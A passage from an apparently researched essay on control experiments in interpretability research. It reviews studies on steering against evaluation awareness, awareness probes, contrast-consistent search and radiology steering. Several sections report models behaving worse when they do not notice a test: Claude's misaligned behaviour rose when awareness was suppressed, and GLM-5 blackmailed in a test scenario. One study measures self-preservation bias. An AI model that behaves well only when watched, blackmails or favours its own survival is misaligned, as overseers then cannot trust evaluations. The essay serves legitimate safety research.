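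*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes null tests as a guideline. It advises auditors to check that researchers ran their method on random models or scrambled labels and that the method performed worse. This is a good default, but the expected result depends on the claim. For example, if sentiment lies along a direction, it should still do so after a random rotation of the activations, so an auditor who insisted on worse performance in that test would reject a correct claim.

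They want researchers to develop such guidelines on a public platform, where people could post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of published work. They cite a case in which two peer-reviewed studies gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that differences in their methods had made them impossible to compare. Biology has a precedent in MIAME, a standard that lists the minimum information researchers must report about experiments measuring gene activity.

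Checking research mainly takes people's time. The reviewers in Bai and colleagues' study spent an average of 3.35 hours on each human-written project, while MechEvalAgent took around an hour. Lan and colleagues point out that researchers get little credit for checking other people's work, and suggest public profiles that record each person's reviews and replications. They had not yet recruited users when they wrote the paper, so it is unclear whether the profiles would be enough of an incentive.

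The tests also take time and compute. Comparing a steering vector with 19 random ones, the fewest that can reach p = 0.05, means running the evaluation 20 times instead of once. That is easy for a small model answering multiple-choice questions, but takes substantial resources for a large model whose long answers need grading. Lan and colleagues accept that exhaustive testing may not be feasible for the largest models, and want guidelines to set only minimum requirements that researchers can revise as they learn which checks are worth running.

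## What happened to conclusions when controls were added

Whether a control is worth running depends partly on how likely it is to change the conclusion. We can't estimate that likelihood from the audits, but individual re-tests show the possible outcomes. A control can overturn a conclusion by producing the same effect without the supposed cause. The conclusion may still be true, but it needs new evidence. A control can also narrow the conclusion, if only part of the effect survives, or leave it unchanged. The result can also be inconclusive, if nobody can tell what the control did.

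### Steering Claude away from noticing a test

The main example is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well only when it notices a test, the test is a poor guide to how it will behave in use. Nanda cited Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour rose from zero to about 8% when Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness.

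*Tim Hua's Shortform* summarises the experiments, in which Anthropic found that the model became more aware of evaluations during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. SAE features related to evaluations, including one for "AI safety", also activated more often. The researchers could make the model mention being tested less often by steering along these features and along vectors built from contrasting statements, such as that a scenario was fictional and that it was real.

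There is separate evidence that this kind of steering can work. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, which Hua co-wrote, trained a model to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code during evaluations but not in ordinary use. A steering vector then made the model act during evaluations as though it were in ordinary use. This is a positive control for the technique, since the researchers knew what behaviour they had trained into the model. But it doesn't show what a similar vector does in a model like Claude, where nobody knows how the model would act if it didn't notice the test.

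The 8% could mean that awareness had been keeping the misaligned behaviour hidden, which is the natural reading. It could also mean that the vector weakened whatever makes the model refuse to do harm, or simply disrupted the model.

Anthropic has used random vectors to check for general disruption. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the results from the system card (the safety report that comes with a model) for a later version of Claude. A vector for the contrast between testing and conversation moderately increased misaligned behaviour and made the model mention evaluations less. The other vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects on both. This is evidence against general disruption, but a vector for a quite different concept might have worked just as well.

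### A book on the top shelf

Joseph Bloom's team at the UK AI Security Institute tried vectors of that sort on GLM-5, using Anthropic's approach. Their 2026 post, *Reproducing steering against evaluation awareness in a large open-weight model*, describes a test scenario in which the model works as an assistant inside a company and has an opportunity to blackmail someone.

The following details come from Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the post. The team reportedly built control vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to evaluation or alignment. One pair described a woman putting a book on either the bottom shelf or the top shelf. Steering with this vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector for the contrast between evaluation and deployment did. Steering towards "bottom shelf" usually led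 to blackmail. When steered towards "top shelf", the model often remarked that it was in an evaluation, and it didn't blackmail anyone.

Several other controls wouldn't have revealed this problem. The team monitored the model's performance on mathematics and tool use to make sure steering hadn't badly damaged it. Reversing the vector wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the book vector had opposite effects in its two directions, as a real concept vector should.

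A vector made from a pair of sentences about a bookshelf can have effects that a random vector can't, probably because the difference between two real sentences lies along directions in which activations normally vary, and the model is more sensitive to those. In SteerCheck, random mixtures of the main directions of variation had larger effects than completely random vectors. A vector from a single pair of sentences also contains every incidental difference between them, as well as the difference in the book's position. The team also followed Anthropic in steering at all layers at once, so a small accidental effect could build up across layers.

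The result is evidence against the claim that the evaluation vector is special, but its implications for the claim that awareness suppresses blackmail are less clear. The book vector changed how often GLM-5 remarked on being tested, so it may have affected blackmail through awareness too. If so, it was a poor negative control, because the first condition Bots and colleagues set for such controls is that they be free of the supposed cause. However, Smith also describes steering that made the model mention evaluations less and, in the runs where it didn't mention them, behave better. If awareness were simply suppressing bad behaviour, one would expect the model to behave worse in those runs.

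The team reportedly thinks Anthropic's experiments probably do reveal real gaming of evaluations, but that more work is needed to be confident. They also tried vectors meant to change what the model thought the evaluation was for, without convincing it that there was no evaluation. In preliminary results, these vectors seemed at least as effective.

Smith concludes that laboratories should rely less on unrelated vectors as a baseline. I think they should use many more. One unrelated vector with a large effect shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. Running 99 more unrelated sentence pairs through the same procedure would show whether the evaluation vector stands out and the book was just an unlucky choice.

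### How much of the effect goes through awareness?

To find out why suppressing awareness changes behaviour, researchers can block one of the possible routes. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues did this for refusals of harmful requests in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), working mainly with the reasoning model QwQ-32B. They compared each neuron's activity in sentences of the model's written reasoning that mentioned a test with its activity in the rest of the same reasoning. They then fixed each of the 5,000 neurons that differed most at its average for the sentences that didn't mention a test.

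Across several models and benchmarks, between 12.6% and 51.8% of reasoning mentioned a test, and fixing the chosen neurons cut this to at most 1.4%. Fixing an equal number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect. Fixing the chosen neurons also worked on benchmarks that the team hadn't used to find them. This is good evidence that these neurons affect whether the model writes about being tested.

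The intervention also made QwQ-32B refuse less often. Refusals fell even in answers where the model hadn't mentioned a test, and its written remarks about being tested accounted for only 4% to 10% of the drop. These results count against the explanation that the model had been refusing because it noticed the test.

Feng and colleagues suspected that the same neurons affect refusal directly. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activity, to the model's residual stream, and many of these vectors have a component along a known refusal direction. The team therefore repeated the intervention while preventing it from changing the layers' outputs along that direction. The model still hardly mentioned tests, but about half of the lost refusals came back. If the intervention had reduced refusals only by making the model less aware of being tested, this restriction should have made little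 difference.

So about half of the effect on refusal was a side effect of the intervention. The written remarks explain a little more, which leaves roughly two-fifths that might come from awareness the model didn't express, or from something else. The team used a probe to look for unexpressed awareness. Before the model began reasoning about a prompt, fixing 30,000 of the chosen neurons lowered the probe's score by 1.98, while fixing 30,000 random ones lowered it by 1.07. The chosen neurons have a larger effect, but a good part of the drop seems to come from fixing so many neurons, whichever ones they are.

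Another way to narrow a steering result is to test each side of the contrast separately. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* built a vector from 270 pairs of prompts that differed in whether a human or a machine would grade the answer. In scenarios about murder and corporate espionage, steering towards the machine grader made a Qwen model behave worse, and steering towards the human grader made it behave better. The vector could work by adding the idea of a machine or by removing the idea of a person. A follow-up post tested a vector that contrasted a human grader with no mention of grading, and the results suggested that most of the harm came from adding the idea of a machine. Results on a different benchmark were less clear.

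A null result can also occur because there was little evaluation awareness to suppress. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) predicted that if models were hiding a bias towards their own survival during tests, suppressing evaluation awareness would raise the measured bias. It didn't rise in either of the two models tested. But in one of them, a Llama model modified by Nvidia, awareness keywords appeared in only 0.8% of the reasoning before steering, so there was little to remove. Steering towards awareness raised this to 5.2% and lowered the measured bias from 56.7% to 39.9%. This is consistent with awareness hiding the bias, but ruling out a general effect of steering would require a comparison with other vectors.

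### Measuring awareness with probes

Researchers also use directions for evaluation awareness as probes, to compare how aware different models are. The usual recipe averages the activations over prompts that announce a test, subtracts the average over prompts that look like ordinary use, and checks how well the resulting direction separates new examples. A model's score is its best result at any layer,

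score = max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|

so 0 is chance and 0.5 is perfect. Two studies had compared these scores across models of different sizes. Chaudhary and colleagues found that they rise with size, and Manek found that they fall.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much the correlation between score and model size depends on the wording of the prompts. Noël paired six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and wrapped each of the 36 pairs around identical task text. On four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. It ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, which includes both published results. Three pairs with the same test announcement gave +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82.

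With only four models, extreme correlations can easily arise by chance. However, the trends weren't just noise from the choice of test examples. When Noël computed each combination's trend separately on two halves of the examples, the halves largely agreed (reliability 0.874). Two other model families also showed trends in both directions.

The problem is that different wordings rank the models differently. Noël measured this with a reliability coefficient from educational testing, where examiners have long had to deal with pupils who do better on some questions than on others:

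Eρ² = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘw/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/kn)

Here σ²ₘ is the variance between models, σ²ₘw is the variance from models responding differently to different wordings, σ²ₘᵢ is the same for test examples, and σ²ᵣ is the remaining variance. The number of wordings is k, and the number of sets of examples is n. A coefficient of 1 would mean perfectly reliable comparisons, and 0.8 is a common target. With one wording and one set of examples, as in most published work, the coefficient was 0.018. Unlimited examples would raise it to only 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. If the models really differ as much as the published scores suggest, about nine wordings would be enough.

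Noël also asked whether a direction needs to carry any information about tests to score well. Manek had released directions that average the difference in activations over 204 pairs of prompts. The label-randomised control, like SteerCheck's, flips the sign of each difference at random before averaging. Across four models and two prompt formats, these meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

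The published scores had to exceed this control by two standard deviations. One of the four models passed with one prompt format, and two different models passed with the other. Manek's released notebook contains both formats without a record of which one produced the published numbers, so it isn't clear which models, if any, should count as passing.

Meaningless directions score high because the two groups of examples in the standard test set differ in format, so almost any direction that responds to the format of a prompt will do well. The "testing" examples are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the "deployment" examples are real requests from users. A classifier that only counts words separates them with an AUROC of 0.993, relying on words like "choice" for one group and "write" for the other.

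A direction-randomised control replaces the real direction with random ones that are about as similar from one layer to the next. This similarity matters because the score is a maximum, so a random direction that changed completely at every layer would get more independent chances at a high score. Noël's own directions scored below the direction-randomised control in six of seven models, but below the label-randomised control in only three. Noël prefers the label-randomised control because the random directions still change too much between distant layers, which makes their scores too high.

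The label-randomised control may also have a weakness. Luo and colleagues found that flipping signs can leave much of the concept in place when the pairs agree with each other. That would matter even more here because this score ignores a direction's sign, so a control that exactly reversed the real direction would get the same score.

Not every published conclusion was overturned. Chaudhary and colleagues' correlation across 15 models fell only from 0.600 to 0.561 when Noël subtracted the advantage that comes from choosing the best layer. Noël couldn't run the stricter direction control on that study because it would have required the original prompts and models with up to 70 billion parameters. Manek reported that the best layer sits at a different depth in larger models. But resampling the test examples typically moved the best layer across 26% of the network, and in one case across 83%,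 so locating the best layer this way is too imprecise to show such a shift.

Noël praises both groups for releasing the files that made the re-analysis possible, and contacted them about an inconsistency in two of the files, but the paper reports no reply. The paper makes claims only about what these scores can show, not about whether models represent being tested.

The directions still fail when the labels are better. Any probe for awareness is hard to check because nobody knows which prompts a model has recognized as tests. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, got around this by training a Qwen model to put the sign § in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the activations before it, using methods built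 on the original model.

Four directions built from contrasting prompts, including one from Anthropic, had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56 across four benchmarks. The best of the ten probes reached 0.661 at the most favourable position in the text. One direction scored 0.931 on a benchmark of reasoning problems, but on that benchmark the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

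Donnelly and colleagues also tried an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. Most of its apparent advantage over the untrained copy came from the team picking the best of 18 ways of questioning it. The oracle's best score was a median of 0.632, while the untrained copy scored 0.362 on the same question. When the team also picked the best of the 18 for the untrained copy, its score rose to 0.580.

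The sign is an imperfect label because it tracks cues that a question comes from a test, such as a multiple-choice format, but not cues about why someone is asking. A direction that captured suspicion of the user's motives could score badly here and still measure a kind of awareness. Still, the result shows that a contrast between prompts about testing and prompts about deployment can't be taken as a measure of awareness without further evidence.

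### Patterns that any concept would show

Some conclusions fail because the evidence for them would have appeared whatever the model had learned. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) reported that a language model's direction for a broad category such as "animal" was perpendicular to the change from "animal" to a narrower category such as "mammal". It also reported that sets of sibling categories, such as mammals, birds and fish, formed the corners of simplices (triangles, tetrahedra and their counterparts in more dimensions).

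In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues found the same geometry for random and nonsensical categories and argued that it is nearly inevitable in a space with so many dimensions.

A simplified version of the calculation, using plain averages instead of Park and colleagues' more elaborate estimate, shows why. Let a be the average vector of all the words in a category, and b the average of a random subset of them. The average of b over all possible subsets is a, so the average of a·(b − a) is exactly zero. A meaningless subcategory is therefore perpendicular to its parent in this sense, apart from random variation. Simplices are also expected, because any three points that don't lie on a line form a triangle, and any four that don't lie in a plane form a tetrahedron. In a space with thousands of dimensions, three points will almost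 never lie on a line, nor four in a plane.

The geometry may well exist, but it isn't evidence that the model has organised its concepts into a hierarchy. Evidence of a hierarchy would require real categories to show something that random categories of the same size don't.

An older case concerns a method for finding out what a model believes without telling the probe any right answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues had proposed it in 2022 under the name contrast-consistent search. For each question, the probe sees one version that ends in "yes" and one that ends in "no", and assigns probabilities p₊ and p₋ that they are true. Training minimises

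(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small if the probe is confident. Truth values meet both conditions, and the probe often separated true answers from false ones.

*Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that every other yes-or-no property of a question also satisfies these conditions. Suppose the property is whether the question ends with the word "banana". A probe that gives p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 for questions that do, and p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1 for questions that don't, has a loss of exactly zero without using any information about the answer.

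"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" proved that a probe can satisfy the consistency conditions of contrast-consistent search (CCS) without tracking knowledge, then tested whether training would find such a probe. When "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the ends of prompts about film reviews, CCS often learned to distinguish these words instead of the review's sentiment. When the prompt included a character's opinion, CCS could learn that opinion. These results overturned the argument that the consistency conditions pick out knowledge. The original accuracy figures were still correct, but they depended on truth being the most prominent difference in those particular prompts.

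### Steering a model that reads chest X-rays

*Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering could improve the diagnosis of pneumonia. Three models gave yes-or-no answers for 624 chest X-rays of children, 390 of them with pneumonia. One steering vector came from 30 statements that pneumonia was present and 30 that it was absent, and another came from 30 X-rays with pneumonia and 30 without. A control vector, made from affirmative and negative phrases, was meant only to push the model towards "yes".

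They scored the answers by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of pneumonia cases the model catches and the share of its pneumonia verdicts that are right. For Google's MedGemma, F1 rose from 0.576 to 0.868 with the pneumonia statements and to 0.859 with the X-rays. The control vector raised it to 0.873.

MedGemma had answered "yes" too rarely, so any change that made "yes" more likely helped. Farina and colleagues got the same improvement without steering by choosing the best cutoff between "yes" and "no" on separate images. With the cutoff chosen this way, the unsteered model scored 0.891, and the steered versions scored between 0.885 and 0.899.

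Another control compared each steering vector in each model with 20 random vectors applied at the same layer and strength. All three steering vectors for CheXOne, a model from Stanford, fell within or near the range of the random ones, as did two of MedGemma's. MedGemma's third vector, derived from pneumonia statements, beat all 20 random vectors, which showed that its effect was unusual, but it still didn't improve the diagnosis once the cutoff was right.

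The third model, Nvidia's NV-Reason, did improve. At the best cutoff, its F1 rose from 0.769 to 0.862 with the pneumonia statements and to 0.873 with the X-rays, and the confidence intervals for both gains excluded zero. The control vector raised F1 by only about 0.03. This is the study's best evidence that steering can help with the task itself.

But before steering, NV-Reason was no better than a rule of diagnosing pneumonia in every child. That rule would catch all the cases and be right 62.5% of the time, which also gives an F1 of 0.769. Steering made NV-Reason moderately useful, but it remained slightly worse than unsteered MedGemma. The comparison with random vectors also used the original cutoff, so it doesn't show how many of them would have improved NV-Reason with a better cutoff.

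### Where the conclusions ended up

Some conclusions still hold after a well-chosen control is added. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added concept vectors to the activations of Claude Opus 4.1 and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. It sometimes said yes, but the vectors might simply have made it say yes to everything. To test this, the researchers injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers. Since the rate of yes answers had plenty of room to rise, a general bias towards "yes" should have been visible.

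The table sorts these cases and some from earlier sections by outcome. The proportions don't measure how often interpretability claims fail, because researchers mostly re-test claims they already doubt, and a control that changes nothing makes a less interesting paper. The outcome in several rows also depends on how one states the claim, since a result can refute a strong version but not a weaker one.

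| Outcome | Claim | What the control showed |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned | A probe trained for consistency finds what a model knows | It can find any yes-or-no property, including the word "banana" |
| Overturned | The geometry of categories shows that a model has learned a hierarchy | Random categories have the same geometry |
| Overturned | Steering improves MedGemma's diagnosis of pneumonia | A push towards "yes" did as much, and a better cutoff made steering unnecessary |
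| Overturned | A direction in one of GPT-2 small's MLP layers carries the signal about names | The same search found a stronger direction in random weights |
| Narrowed | Llama-2 and Pythia learn where places are | Token embeddings already carry much of the information |
| Narrowed | High scores show that an SAE has found what a model learned | Random baselines come close on several measures, but trained features are more abstract |
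| Narrowed | QwQ-32B refuses because it notices tests | About half of the effect came from changing refusal directly, as Feng and colleagues found |
| Narrowed | Steering improves the diagnosis of pneumonia in general | It helped one model of three |
| Unchanged | Pythia uses a sentiment direction | Random directions had almost no effect |
| Unchanged | BERT uses information about parts of speech | Removing random directions did far less damage |
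| Unchanged | Claude's reports of injected thoughts are more than a habit of saying yes | The same vectors didn't produce yes answers to other questions |
| Undecided | Steering against evaluation awareness reveals what a model would do outside a test | An unrelated vector had a similar effect on GLM-5, perhaps by changing awareness too |
| Undecided | Probe scores show that particular Qwen models recognise tests | The models that beat the control depend on the prompt format, as Noël found |
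| Undecided | SteerCheck's vector acts specifically on sycophancy | The shuffled-label controls contained much of the same concept |
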